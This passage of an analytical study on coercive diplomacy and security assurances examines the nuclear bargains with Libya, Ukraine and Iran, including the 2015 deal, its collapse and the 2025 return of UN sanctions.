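A terrorist attack was an obstacle to any such deal. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over the Scottish town of Lockerbie and killed 270 people. The United States and Britain charged two Libyan agents, and the Security Council imposed sanctions in 1992. Libya made overtures that year about Lockerbie and its weapons, but Washington would not negotiate until Libya handed over the suspects. The victims' families had great influence in Congress and opposed any softer policy.

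In August 1998 the United States and Britain offered to let a Scottish court try the two Lockerbie suspects in the Netherlands. The Security Council would suspend UN sanctions once they arrived, while separate American sanctions would remain until Libya dealt with its weapons. Pauly sees this as a successful case of attaching a separate punishment to each demand.

Gaddafi still suspected that the trial would be a step towards overthrowing him. Jentleson and Whytock's *Who “Won” Libya?* reports that Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, and Nelson Mandela, South Africa's president, assured him that the suspects would "not be used to undermine the Libyan regime". The suspects arrived for trial in April 1999.

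Secret talks between American, British and Libyan officials began the next month. Martin Indyk, who led the American side, later wrote that Libya offered at the first meeting to end its weapons programmes. The Americans put Lockerbie first, partly because their intelligence agencies saw no urgent danger from the weapons. In 2000 they suspended the talks for fear of a leak during the presidential election. William Burns took over when the talks resumed in October 2001, and told the Libyans that the United States had no interest in regime change. In August 2003 Libya agreed to pay the victims' families $2.7 billion to settle the Lockerbie case, and the Security Council then lifted its sanctions permanently.

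Libya was still buying nuclear equipment while it negotiated. In late 2001 or early 2002 it paid between $100 million and $200 million for a plant with 10,000 centrifuges. The seller was A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer who ran a black market in nuclear technology and also supplied a warhead design. The purchases, like North Korea's secret enrichment programme, could have been insurance or a sign of bad faith.

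### The seized centrifuges and the December announcement

Shortly before the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, Gaddafi's son Saif al-Islam told British intelligence that Libya was interested in "clearing the air" about its weapons. Talks made little progress over the next six months. The Libyans asked for a non-aggression pact and were told to disarm first. When a CIA officer and his British counterpart met Gaddafi in September, he angrily denied having such weapons.

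In October the Americans and British intercepted the *BBC China*, a German-owned ship bound for Libya, at the Italian port of Taranto. They removed five containers of centrifuge equipment, which the ship's manifest listed as used machine parts. John Bolton, a hawkish State Department official who knew nothing of the talks, planned to announce the seizure at a press conference. The CIA's director stopped him, and negotiators told Libya's intelligence chief about the seizure in private.

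Saif al-Islam later said this discretion persuaded his father that the two governments were not looking for an excuse to attack. Libya let inspectors in within two weeks but still hid much of its nuclear work. In November the CIA confronted the Libyans with a recording of Khan discussing centrifuges with the head of their programme. In December a second team of inspectors saw the uranium gas Khan had supplied, and Libya handed over the warhead designs.

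Then American soldiers captured Saddam, and Gaddafi hesitated again. He suggested postponing the announcement and asked for further assurances that the United States would not try to overthrow him. When Tony Blair, the British prime minister, telephoned him, Gaddafi said he feared the United States would attack if he admitted to having banned weapons. Blair promised that Britain and the United States would respond positively if Gaddafi was explicit about the programmes and about ending them. Libya made its announcement on 19 December.

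### What Libya gave up and what it received

The table combines the accounts of Pauly and of Jentleson and Whytock.

| Period | What Libya did | What Libya received |
|---|---|---|
| December 2003 | Promised to end its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes, give up longer-range missiles and accept inspections | Public statements from Bush and Blair promising better relations |
| January to March 2004 | Joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, ratified the nuclear test ban treaty and signed up to wider IAEA inspections | An end to the American travel ban and the first steps towards restoring diplomatic ties |
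| April to September 2004 | Finished shipping out everything it had acquired from Khan's network | An end to most American sanctions |
| May and June 2006 | No new concession on weapons | Full diplomatic relations and removal from the American list of state sponsors of terrorism |

Pauly dates the lifting of most American sanctions to April 2005, but Jentleson and Whytock cite White House announcements from April and September 2004.

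Libya gave up its equipment within nine months, long before it had received all the benefits offered in return. Washington kept providing these benefits even though Libya had little left to withhold, at least partly for the sake of its own reputation. According to William Tobey, a member of Bush's National Security Council staff, Bush and Blair explicitly discussed wanting to persuade other governments to follow Libya's example.

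The promise not to attack Libya was less firm than the economic benefits. The United States never put it in a formal document. Britain did so in June 2006, when it and Libya signed a letter promising not to use force against each other's territorial integrity or political independence.

### Did the Iraq war or the negotiations decide it?

Bush and his vice-president, Dick Cheney, presented Libya's disarmament as a result of the Iraq war. Cheney often pointed out that Gaddafi made his announcement five days after Saddam's capture. Indyk replied that disarming Libya had not required a war, because Libya had offered to disarm in 1999.

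Jentleson and Whytock give a broader explanation. They argue that coercive diplomacy is most likely to succeed when the coercer's strategy meets three conditions:

- *Proportionality* means that the coercer's aims fit its limited means. They put the crucial threshold between changing a government's policy and changing the government.
- *Reciprocity* means that both sides understand which benefit answers which concession, so the target knows that it must give something up and will receive something for it.
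- *Coercive credibility* means that the target believes refusal will cost it something, whether through force, sanctions or other pressure.

They find that Ronald Reagan's policy failed in the 1980s because his aims were too large for the limited force and sanctions he used, and he offered Libya little in return. From 1989 to 1998 the threats were more credible and the aims more limited, but the US government still would not bargain, and the results were mixed. Only the policy of 1999 to 2003 met all three conditions.

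They also look at conditions inside Libya, where low oil prices, sanctions and mismanagement had damaged the economy. American companies had built much of the oil industry, and Libyan engineers were searching junkyards for spare parts they could not buy under sanctions. In 1998 Gaddafi sided with officials who wanted foreign investment against those who wanted to keep defying the West.

Too much changed at once for the comparison to show how much each of the three conditions contributed. By 1999 Gaddafi had also survived a coup attempt and an Islamist revolt. Jentleson and Whytock disagree with Pauly about the 1990s. They think the United States had already stopped seeking regime change, so the missing element was reciprocity. Pauly thinks it kept that aim until 1998, in which case Libya had no acceptable deal available.

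The two accounts are closer on the Iraq war. Jentleson and Whytock accept that American force was a factor but doubt that it was the most important one. Pauly argues that the invasion made the American threat more believable without making Gaddafi feel any safer about disarming. Libya was still importing centrifuge parts six months after Baghdad fell, and Saddam's capture almost delayed the announcement. But the evidence of what Gaddafi thought comes mostly from his son and Western negotiators, who had reasons to emphasise trust, just as Bush and Cheney had reasons to emphasise fear.

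Jakobsen, who counts Libya as a lasting success, thinks it took coercion, inducements and confidence-building together to change Gaddafi's mind. This fits the record better than crediting either the Iraq war or friendly talks alone. Libya made its offer in 1999, before the war, but its later purchases from Khan suggest that talks were not enough. The war probably hastened a decision Libya was already considering, but Gaddafi would not act on it until he had been reassured several times that he could stay in power.

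### The intervention of 2011

In February 2011 Libyans rose against Gaddafi, and his forces started to retake rebel towns. On 17 March the Security Council authorised military action to protect civilians, and two days later American, British and French forces began attacking. NATO soon took over the campaign. Rebel fighters captured and killed Gaddafi on 20 October.

Within days of the first air strikes, North Korea's foreign ministry said that the United States had coaxed Libya into disarming with promises of security and better relations, and had then attacked it.

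On this view, no ruler should ever again believe a promise to leave him in power. The usual reply is that the intervention in Libya was a response to an uprising more than seven years after the 2003 weapons deal and had nothing to do with that deal, that the Security Council had authorised it, and that nobody had promised Gaddafi he could do as he liked to his own people. Evidence from Washington supports this account of American motives. Pauly compares the memoirs of several participants in the White House debate and finds no sign that any senior official raised the 2003 deal. President Barack Obama recalled only that a few younger staff members worried that countries like Iran might conclude they needed nuclear weapons.

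That evidence shows that the Americans had not planned a trap, but it is hardly reassuring to other rulers, because it means the promise had almost no influence on the US decision about whether to attack. Pauly concludes that the United States broke its assurance and Britain a written commitment. Britain could answer that its letter used much the same language as the UN Charter, which allows force that the Security Council authorises. But a ruler deciding whether to disarm will care much less about the legal grounds for his overthrow than about whether keeping his weapons would prevent it.

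It is doubtful that they would have in this case. One intelligence estimate at the time of the deal was that Libya could build a warhead by 2007, but analysts later decided that this had overstated Libya's abilities. Libyan scientists had struggled even to assemble the equipment they bought. If Gaddafi had kept the programme, he might still have had no bomb in 2011, and he would have faced sanctions and perhaps an earlier attack. A working bomb could not have stopped the uprising, though it might well have deterred NATO from intervening.

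North Korea was also defending a choice it had already made, since it had tested nuclear weapons in 2006 and 2009. Gaddafi's fate did not end nuclear bargaining. Iran accepted limits on its programme in 2015, although it kept its enrichment plants.

Although the events of 2011 did not make every such promise worthless, they showed that a promise made to settle a dispute over weapons may not survive a different crisis under a different president. This risk matters most to rulers who expect to use violence against their own people, and many of the governments that coercers want to disarm have such rulers.

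### Ukraine: assurances without a threat of bombing

Ukraine had about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads on its territory when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, although Moscow kept the means to launch them. The United States used offers of aid and the prospect of isolation to press Ukraine to give them up, but it did not threaten to bomb the missile sites. The last warheads left for Russia in 1996.

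In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's independence and existing borders. They also promised not to use force against Ukraine, except in self-defence or as the UN Charter otherwise allows, and not to use economic pressure to gain advantages from it. They agreed to ask the Security Council to act if Ukraine faced aggression involving nuclear weapons, and to consult if questions arose about the commitments. The memorandum did not oblige anyone to defend Ukraine and set no penalty for breaking the promises.

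Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and backed an armed revolt in eastern Ukraine. Ukraine called for the consultations the memorandum provided for, but Russia refused to take part. President Vladimir Putin suggested that the revolution in Kyiv that February might have created a new state, with which Russia had signed nothing. In February 2022 Russia invaded the rest of the country. The United States and Britain responded to both attacks with sanctions, and from 2022 they sent large quantities of weapons, but they did not send troops to fight, which the memorandum did not require.

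Russia delivered the reactor fuel it owed Ukraine in exchange for the warheads, but twenty years after signing, it broke its promise to respect Ukraine's borders. By then Ukraine had nothing left to withhold. Keeping the warheads would have been difficult, however. Ukraine would have had to gain control over them, maintain them without Russian help and endure isolation while its economy was collapsing. Keeping them might also have given Russia a reason to attack much sooner.

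## Sanctions relief for Iran: the 2015 nuclear deal and the US withdrawal

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions that had roughly halved its oil exports. The agreement is formally called the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action. Unlike Libya and Ukraine, Iran could still respond if the other side broke its commitments, because it had a working enrichment plant and hadn't destroyed its spare centrifuges. It used both after President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in 2018.

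### The failed offers of 2003 to 2008

The crisis began in August 2002, when satellite images revealed that Iran was hiding an enrichment plant at Natanz. To keep the matter away from the Security Council, Iran opened talks with Britain, France and Germany, and in October 2003 it suspended enrichment. It also secretly halted the AMAD Plan, a project to build five nuclear warheads, but continued some of the research under cover. According to Pauly, Iran reportedly sent Washington a letter that year offering to discuss its nuclear programme and regional security. Its first request was for the United States to stop supporting outside efforts to change Iran's political system, but Washington did not reply.

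The Europeans offered better trade terms, but they could not promise that the United States, which wanted Iran to have no enrichment at all, would respect a compromise. Iran rejected their final offer in August 2005 and soon restarted its nuclear work. Pauly blames the failure on the American absence, but he concedes that this is a weak test of his theory, because the threat of invasion had also faded by then, with American forces fighting an insurgency in Iraq.

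In June 2006 the United States joined a new offer that might eventually allow Iran an enrichment plant if it first suspended its current enrichment work. Condoleezza Rice, the secretary of state, would not discuss a promise not to attack, saying, "Security assurances are not on the table." A senior Iranian official replied that Washington still wanted to overthrow his government. Pauly finds little evidence that Washington wanted this, so the Bush administration was apparently withholding a promise it could have kept. Iran refused to suspend enrichment, and in December the Security Council imposed its first sanctions.

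### Oil sanctions, sabotage and the Oman channel

Barack Obama tried reassurance first. In 2009 he wrote twice to Khamenei, who ignored his proposal for direct talks. The United States and its partners also offered fuel for a research reactor in Tehran in exchange for much of Iran's enriched uranium. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad was interested, but backed out when domestic critics accused him of weakness. In September 2009 the public learned of a second hidden enrichment plant, dug into a mountain at Fordow. Late that year Stuxnet, a cyberattack widely attributed to the United States and Israel, began damaging Iranian centrifuges.

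The sanctions then became much harsher. A June 2010 Security Council resolution linked Iran's oil revenue to its nuclear programme, which gave the European Union grounds to ban Iranian oil in 2012. American law made foreign banks choose between doing business with Iran's central bank and doing business in the United States. In March 2012 the EU cut Iranian banks off from SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use to arrange international payments. By Pauly's figures, Iran's economy shrank by 9% from 2012 to 2014, its currency lost 56% of its value and inflation reached 40%.

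The threat of force grew at the same time. The Pentagon publicised a 30,000-pound bomb designed to reach bunkers such as Fordow. Jake Sullivan, then an American official, recalls that the United States conspicuously stationed aircraft around the region to show Iran that American forces could strike.

In the summer of 2012 Sullivan and a colleague met Iranian officials secretly in Oman. The talks sped up after Hassan Rouhani won Iran's presidency in June 2013, having promised to seek sanctions relief. In August the Americans said they would consider very limited enrichment under close inspection. An interim agreement followed in November. Its text, in the Arms Control Association's *APPENDIX C*, refers to a future "mutually defined enrichment programme". Iran stopped enriching above 5%, diluted its 20% uranium and gained access to $7 billion of frozen assets. The full deal took another twenty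 months.

### Did assurance or pressure move Iran?

There is a strong case that sanctions pushed Iran to negotiate. Obama's friendlier approach had failed before the sanctions began to hurt, and the Oman talks began within months of the oil ban and Iran's loss of access to the SWIFT banking network. Rouhani told voters that it was good for centrifuges to spin, as long as people's lives were spinning too.

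Pauly accepts that Iran would not have conceded without this pain. He argues that the pain was not enough, because Iran had three reasons to expect punishment even after a deal, and American negotiators worked on all three:

- *Washington might relabel the sanctions.* The same measures punished Iran for its nuclear work, missiles, support for terrorism and human rights record. The negotiators agreed in detail which people and companies would get relief. They also read "nuclear-related" loosely enough to cover the central bank, which the United States had officially accused of money laundering.
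- *Congress or Israel might wreck the deal.* In March 2015, 47 Republican senators warned Iran in an open letter that a future president could cancel an agreement "with the stroke of a pen". The administration negotiated a law under which the deal would stand unless Congress voted it down, in practice by two-thirds of each house. To restrain Israel, it withheld tanker aircraft and heavy bombs, and sent senior officials to visit so often in 2012 that an attack would have endangered or embarrassed them.
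- *Iran might incriminate itself.* The Americans did not insist on a confession about past weapons work, because they thought they already knew the facts. In 2018 Israeli agents stole part of Iran's nuclear archive from a Tehran warehouse. Pauly compared the published files with earlier inspection reports and found more detail but few surprises.

We cannot tell from the timing which explanation is right, because the oil ban, the first Oman meeting and the end of Israel's serious preparations for an attack all came in 2012. The argument about Israel is the weakest of the three. Colin Kahl, an Obama official, told Pauly that the Iranians assumed Israel would attack only with American permission. If he was right, they did not see Israel as a separate danger, and restraining it should have made little difference to them.

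The Iranian negotiators' questions are better evidence. They asked what would happen if a Republican became president, and they went through the mechanics of sanctions relief step by step. But any negotiator would check how promised benefits will be delivered, and most of this testimony comes from American officials, who have an interest in saying that they reassured Iran. In April 2015 Khamenei was still warning his own negotiators that the Americans would "laugh at you" once they had what they wanted. He let the deal go ahead anyway. He may have considered the risk acceptable because Iran would keep its enrichment plant, without ever believing the promise.

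Since Pauly counts sanctions relief as an assurance, any evidence that it influenced Iran supports his theory almost by definition. He also plays down the American concession on enrichment, quoting Richard Nephew, a former State Department sanctions official, who thinks Iran had taken it for granted since before the talks. But the 2006 offer would have required Iran to stop enriching first, and an enrichment plant that keeps running is worth more than the possibility of one later. Ndzana Ndzana (2024), in *Understanding coercive nuclear reversal dynamics*, compares Iran with Libya and South Africa and credits a wider range of factors. He concludes that a coercer needs more resolve than its target, but also an understanding of the target's motives, demands the target can accept, and believable incentives.

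### What each side gave

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015) contains the full text of the deal. The table compares the deal's main limits with Iran's position beforehand. The centrifuge and stockpile figures come from Senator Manchin's office.

| | Before | Under the deal | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed centrifuges | About 19,000 | 6,104, of which 5,060 could enrich uranium | 10 years |
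| Enriched uranium | About 10,000 kg | 300 kg | 15 years |
| Enrichment level | Up to 20% until the interim deal | 3.67% | 15 years |
| Fordow | Enriching uranium | No uranium on the site | 15 years |
| Arak heavy-water reactor | Unfinished, and well suited to making plutonium | A new design, with all spent fuel sent abroad | Life of the reactor |

The stockpile limit applied to uranium in the form of gas. The gas is only about two-thirds uranium by weight, so 300 kg of it at 3.67% enrichment contains roughly 7.4 kg of uranium-235, less than a third of the IAEA's 25 kg threshold for a possible bomb. To reach that threshold, Iran would also have had to enrich a good deal of fresh uranium, which is why the limit on centrifuges mattered.

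Negotiators summarised the effect of the limits as *breakout time*, the time Iran would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. This excludes the time needed to turn the uranium into a weapon. American officials estimated that the deal would lengthen breakout time from two or three months to about a year for the first decade. They chose a year because it seemed long enough to detect a rush to build a bomb and then to destroy the plants, so the deal still relied on the threat of force.

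Inspectors could monitor Iran's centrifuge parts for 20 years and the output of its uranium mills for 25. For 15 years, the deal also provided a fast procedure for settling disputes if Iran refused inspectors access to a suspicious site. Iran promised never to seek nuclear weapons.

Iran had to act before it received sanctions relief. By 16 January 2016, the IAEA had certified that Iran had got rid of 98% of its enriched uranium, removed more than 13,000 centrifuges and taken out the core of the Arak reactor, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. That day, the Security Council's earlier sanctions resolutions lapsed and the EU lifted its bans on Iranian oil and banking. The United States stopped punishing foreign companies for dealing with Iran's oil, banking, shipping and car industries. It also allowed sales of passenger aircraft to Iran and imports of Iranian carpets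 and food.

Most American companies still could not trade with Iran. Sanctions over terrorism, missiles and human rights stayed in force, and VOA reported that more than $3.7 billion of Iranian assets remained frozen on such grounds. Iran did regain access to a much larger sum of its own money. A 2012 American law had in effect trapped its oil earnings in the countries that bought the oil. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran Sanctions* (2016) put the reserves that Iran could now use at nearly $60 billion, after subtracting what it owed creditors.

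### How snapback worked

The other governments wanted to be able to restore UN sanctions quickly if Iran cheated. Normally this would take a new resolution, which Russia or China could veto. The deal reversed the procedure, so that the Council had to vote to keep the relief:

1. A government that thought another was breaking the deal took its complaint to a joint commission, and then to foreign ministers or a three-member advisory board. This stage could take up to 35 days, or longer by agreement.
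2. If still dissatisfied, it could notify the Security Council of "significant non-performance".
3. The Council then had 30 days to vote on a resolution *continuing* the relief. If no member proposed one within ten days, the Council's president had to.
4. If the resolution failed, all the old sanctions returned at the end of the 30 days. They did not apply retroactively to contracts that companies had already signed.

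Any permanent member could veto the resolution in the third step, so the United States, Britain or France could restore the sanctions alone. Iran could also complain to the joint commission, but snapback was no use to it because it only restored sanctions on Iran. If the other side failed to deliver, Iran's remedy was to stop keeping its own promises, and it said in advance that it would do so if sanctions returned.

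Snapback is a clear case of the assurance dilemma. It made the threat to punish cheating much more credible, because Iran's friends on the Security Council could not block the return of sanctions. But it also let one hostile government end the relief for everyone, even if Iran complied. The power was due to expire on 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal took effect.

### Why the relief was weak while the deal held

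Obama waived most of the American sanctions instead of repealing them. Each law let him suspend its effects for a fixed period, from 30 days to a year, so the waivers had to be renewed repeatedly.

Obama had little choice but to suspend sanctions rather than end them, because Congress had tied them by law to issues beyond Iran's nuclear programme. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran* (2026) explains that, to end most of the sanctions in the main 2010 law, a president must certify that Iran has stopped supporting terrorism and has dismantled its ballistic missiles and any nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The 2015 deal required nothing about terrorism or missiles. After eight years, the United States was committed only to "seek" legislation to end the sanctions permanently, much as Clinton had promised North Korea that he would seek money for its reactors.

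The deal was not a treaty either. A treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, and Obama did not have the votes. Ratification would have made leaving more awkward but not impossible. George W. Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, thirty years after the Senate approved it.

Companies could see all this too. Suppose that in early 2016 a European oil company was considering a ten-year project in Iran. Sanctions relief would have to last through the US presidential elections of 2016, 2020 and 2024. If the company thought each election had a 30% chance of ending the relief, the chance of it lasting through all three was about 34%.

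Banks were more immediately worried about being fined, since several had already paid very large American fines for breaking earlier sanctions. The Revolutionary Guards, a branch of Iran's armed forces with large business interests, remained under sanctions. Nephew told Pauly that American officials had deliberately encouraged the belief that the Guards were everywhere in the Iranian economy, to deter even legal business. After the deal, the same officials had to persuade banks that legal business was safe, and many banks stayed away. Signing the deal could not undo the damage this campaign had done to the promise of sanctions relief.

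The relief still helped Iran's economy, which grew by 13.4% in 2016, mostly because Iran could sell oil again. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran Sanctions* reported in 2017 that foreign energy companies had begun to invest, that aircraft makers had sold Iran new airliners, and that the relief had helped Rouhani win re-election. Khamenei nevertheless complained that Iran could not bring its money home and that Washington was working to block the benefits. Oil sales recovered quickly because buyers could stop whenever the politics changed, while investors and banks needed confidence that the relief would last.

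### The case against the deal and the case for it

Critics objected most to the expiry dates. The Bipartisan Policy Center warned that from the eighth year Iran could build and store advanced centrifuges, ready to install as soon as the first limits ended. After fifteen years the caps on enrichment level and stockpile would also expire, and Iran could move close to a bomb without breaking the deal. If Iran waited, it would have a large enrichment industry with international approval and no sanctions.

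The critics also thought the deal gave away leverage over Iran's other conduct. It did not require Iran to stop arming groups such as Hezbollah in Lebanon, and Iran could use some of the released money to fund them. The Security Council only "called upon" Iran not to develop missiles designed to carry nuclear warheads, and only for eight years. For the people threatened by those missiles and militias, dealing with the nuclear issue separately meant putting their concerns last.

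Defenders answered that the realistic alternatives were worse. Air strikes might delay the programme by a few years, and more sanctions might never produce a better offer. The advanced centrifuges that Iran could build from the eighth year would lack rotors, the part that spins, and would sit in storage under constant monitoring. Inspectors would keep watching the supply of parts long after the other limits ended, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty would still forbid Iran from building a bomb. Defenders also argued that fifteen years was long enough for Iran's leaders, or their interests, to change.

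The Obama administration said that it could use other policies to deal with missiles and militias, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran Nuclear Agreement* (2016). Pauly's theory partly supports this approach, since a deal that depended on settling every grievance at once would probably never have happened. Iran's neighbours also had more reason to want it without a bomb if it was going to be dangerous in other ways. In 2017 the European allies were still urging Washington to keep the agreement because they thought it made the region more stable.

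The two sides disagreed mainly about what would happen in the extra years the deal provided, and it didn't last long enough to show who was right. If it had survived, the cap on centrifuges would have ended in January 2026, but the limits on uranium enrichment (3.67%) and the enriched uranium stockpile (300 kg) would have run until January 2031.

### The withdrawal and Iran's breaches

Donald Trump had called the agreement the "worst deal ever". For his first year in office he reluctantly renewed the sanctions waivers on his advisers' recommendation, while threatening to leave unless Iran renegotiated. Inspectors kept reporting that Iran was within the deal's limits. On 8 May 2018 Trump announced that the United States was leaving. It restored all the suspended sanctions within 180 days, and on 5 November the Treasury added more than 700 people, companies, aircraft and ships to its sanctions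 lists. Trump needed no vote in Congress because he based his order on a national emergency over Iran, which Bill Clinton had declared in 1995 and presidents had renewed every year since.

Two weeks after the announcement, Mike Pompeo, the secretary of state, set out twelve demands, including that Iran end all enrichment, stop developing missiles that could carry nuclear weapons, withdraw its forces from Syria and abandon the armed groups it supported across the region. In Pauly's terms, this recombined all the issues that Obama had separated. John Bolton, the national security adviser, had written a few months earlier that American policy should be to end the Islamic Revolution. Iranian officials therefore had little reason to think that giving way on enrichment would be enough.

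Rouhani said that Iran would stay in the deal as long as it received the economic benefits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran Nuclear Agreement and U.S. Exit*. Britain, France and Germany wanted to provide them but could not make their companies risk losing access to the American market. In January 2019 they set up a payment channel called INSTEX to allow trade without moving money between Europe and Iran. A European importer of Iranian goods would pay a European exporter who was owed money by an Iranian customer, and that customer would pay the Iranian firm that had supplied the importer. INSTEX completed one transaction, for medical supplies, in March 2020, and its owners closed it three years later.

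Iran waited a year after the US withdrawal before responding. In the spring of 2019, the United States ended sanctions exemptions for the countries that still bought Iranian oil. That July, Iran exceeded the deal's stockpile limit and began enriching uranium to about 4.5%. It resumed enrichment at Fordow in November. It began enriching to 20% in January 2021 and to 60% in April, days after an explosion at Natanz that it blamed on Israel. Each step increased the pressure on the other side. Iran could reverse most of them, but its engineers would keep the knowledge they gained from running advanced centrifuges.

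Pauly treats this period as a natural experiment. When Iran made concessions between 2013 and 2015, its oil exports had fallen to just over a million barrels a day. They fell to that level again in 2018 and were below half a million by 2020, but this time Iran expanded its programme. The comparison shows that economic pressure alone was not enough to win concessions, but it does not isolate the effect of the missing assurance, because the United States was also demanding far more than in 2015, including that Iran give up the enrichment plant it had refused to surrender for a decade. Iranian leaders could also hope that Trump would lose the next election.

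### The guarantee Iran asked for

Joe Biden wanted to return to the deal, and talks began in Vienna in April 2021. The Iranians would not meet the Americans, so the other governments carried messages between them. By June the negotiators had reportedly solved most of the technical problems. According to Pauly, the remaining issue was Iran's request for a written commitment that no future American government would leave again. An American official called this "a reasonable-sounding demand that no real democracy can make".

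In 2021, Biden could promise to keep renewing the waivers while he was in office, but he could not promise that his successor would do the same. Trump had already withdrawn from the deal in 2018 and reimposed sanctions. Even a new law would have lasted only until Congress changed it.

American presidents can more easily bind their successors to sanctions than to sanctions relief. In its last weeks, the first Trump administration built what its officials called a "sanctions wall", reimposing measures under terrorism and other headings to make it politically harder for a later president to lift them. Congress can also make sanctions harder to lift. Trump had designated the Revolutionary Guards as a terrorist organisation in 2019, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the 2026 appropriations act forbids the government from using the act's funds to revoke that designation. Under the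 2015 review law, a president must also send Congress any nuclear agreement with Iran and may not ease statutory sanctions during a 30-day review, but no comparable rule delays a president who wants to reimpose them.

The talks continued into 2022 and failed. Besides the guarantee, the obstacles included Iran's demands that the United States withdraw the terrorist designation and that the IAEA close an investigation into traces of undeclared uranium. If Iran's government had decided to stay close to a bomb, it could have used any of these demands as an excuse. But Iran's doubt was reasonable whatever its motives, and the Americans had no good answer to it.

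Iran could instead have asked for relief that is hard to take back, such as cash up front, or for the right to keep its advanced centrifuges in storage so that it could quickly resume enrichment. Either would have made the deal less dependent on American promises but harder to defend in Washington, where critics already thought Iran had received too much money and kept too many centrifuges.

### The return of UN sanctions in 2025

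The UN sanctions relief lasted seven years longer than the American relief. In August 2020 the Trump administration tried to trigger snapback, but nearly all other Security Council members said the United States had given up the right to do so when it left the deal. Britain, France and Germany kept that right until October 2025.

Britain, France and Germany triggered the return of UN sanctions on 28 August 2025, two months after Israel and the United States had bombed Iran's nuclear sites. They still offered to postpone the deadline if Iran resumed talks with the United States, met its obligations to inspectors and dealt with its stock of highly enriched uranium, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*. The Europeans said Iran did not engage seriously, while Iran's foreign minister said he had made "good and doable proposals".

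On 19 September a resolution to continue the relief failed in the Council, with four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. The resolution had too few votes to pass even without a veto. But the reversed procedure still decided the outcome, because Russia and China voted to keep the relief and could have vetoed an ordinary resolution to reimpose sanctions. A week later the Council rejected their proposal to delay the sanctions until April 2026. The old measures, including an arms embargo, asset freezes and restrictions on missiles and nuclear technology, returned on 27 September, as Massoud (2025) had reported they would in *UN Security Council votes to reimpose 'snapback' sanctions on Iran*.

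The governments disagreed about who had broken the deal. France's representative listed the limits Iran had exceeded since 2019. China's representative replied that the United States had left first and had deprived Iran of the benefits it was due. Russia argued that the Europeans had broken the deal themselves and had no right to use snapback. The French and Chinese accounts are both accurate, and the deal did not settle which breach excused the other. It let any participant stop meeting its commitments if it judged that the other side had not met its own, and it let the Europeans restore sanctions if they found that Iran was not complying, whatever the reason.

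The economic effect was probably modest, since American sanctions had already driven away most of Iran's foreign customers except China. The legal effect was larger, because the restored resolutions require Iran to suspend all enrichment. As Ray Takeyh of the Council on Foreign Relations pointed out, the demand for zero enrichment was "no longer solely an American position". The Europeans had also used their last threat under the deal, and Iran had lost the last of the sanctions relief it could have hoped to keep by complying.

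## Offers made during and after strikes: Iran in 2025 and 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran in June 2025 and again in February 2026. Both times, American and Iranian officials were negotiating over Iran's nuclear programme and had arranged to meet again. The second attack began a war. The United States and Iran tried to end it with an agreement that promised Iran oil sales, access to its frozen money and eventually the lifting of all sanctions, but the agreement broke down within three weeks.

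### The 2025 talks and the June strikes

Trump's letter of March 2025 led to talks that April. The two sides held five rounds before mid-June, with Omani mediators shuttling between the delegations (Ebrahim and Salem, *Trump confirms more talks with Iran as Tehran stands firm*, 2026). The main obstacle was an American demand that Iran stop enriching uranium on its own soil, according to Reuters' *Trump curiosity, Araqchi defiance shape Thursday's US-Iran nuclear talks narrative*.

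To get round this obstacle, the negotiators discussed a regional consortium in which Iran and neighbouring states would jointly own an enrichment plant and share its fuel. Iran could then have said that it still enriched uranium, and the United States that Iran no longer had its own plant. But Iran wanted the centrifuges on its soil, and the United States wanted them elsewhere. A shared plant in Iran might also have protected the country, because an attack would have endangered the staff and property of America's Gulf partners. This is speculation, and no public evidence shows that Iranian leaders saw the consortium this way.

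The sixth round of talks was due on 15 June. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear and military sites on 13 June, and American aircraft bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. Trump had given Iran 60 days to make a deal, but by agreeing to meet after that deadline, Washington had implied that Iran still had time. Trump's remark that Israel had struck on day 61 suggested instead that Iran had suffered the consequences of ignoring the deadline. Iranian officials had to wonder whether the United States had failed to restrain its ally or had used the talks as cover, and either would be a reason to doubt its next promise.

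The Israeli attack also disrupted inspections. Earlier that month, Iran had told the IAEA about an enrichment facility at Isfahan, and inspectors were due to visit it on the day Israel struck, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026). Iran then barred inspectors from the bombed sites, which violated its safeguards agreement.

The bombing stopped Iran's enrichment, but *Assessing the Islamabad MOU and the U.S.-Iran Nuclear Negotiations* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reports that the materials and technology Iran would need for a bomb survived. They included roughly 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. This contains about 264 kg of uranium-235, enough for about ten bombs at the IAEA's threshold of 25 kg each. The bombing had wrecked the centrifuges, but the United States still needed Iran's cooperation to recover the uranium and find out what else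 was left.

### Negotiating beside an aircraft carrier

The United States and Iran resumed talks in Oman on 6 February 2026. The American delegation included Admiral Brad Cooper, the commander of US forces in the Middle East, who attended in dress uniform. KIOS's *U.S. holds indirect talks with Iran, with a U.S. military commander present* (2026) reports that Trump had sent an aircraft carrier, then off the Iranian coast, after Iran killed thousands of people in a crackdown on protests. Abbas Araghchi, Iran's foreign minister, called the mutual mistrust "a serious challenge" and said that Washington would have to stop threatening Iran before any dialogue.

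The threat had several purposes. Trump had said he would attack if Iran used lethal force against protesters or refused a nuclear deal, and he wanted Iran to cut back its missiles and its support for armed groups. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, insisted that any negotiations cover the missiles and armed groups as well. These are entangled demands in Pauly's sense. If Iran gave way on enrichment alone, the United States could use the same aircraft carrier to press it on the other demands.

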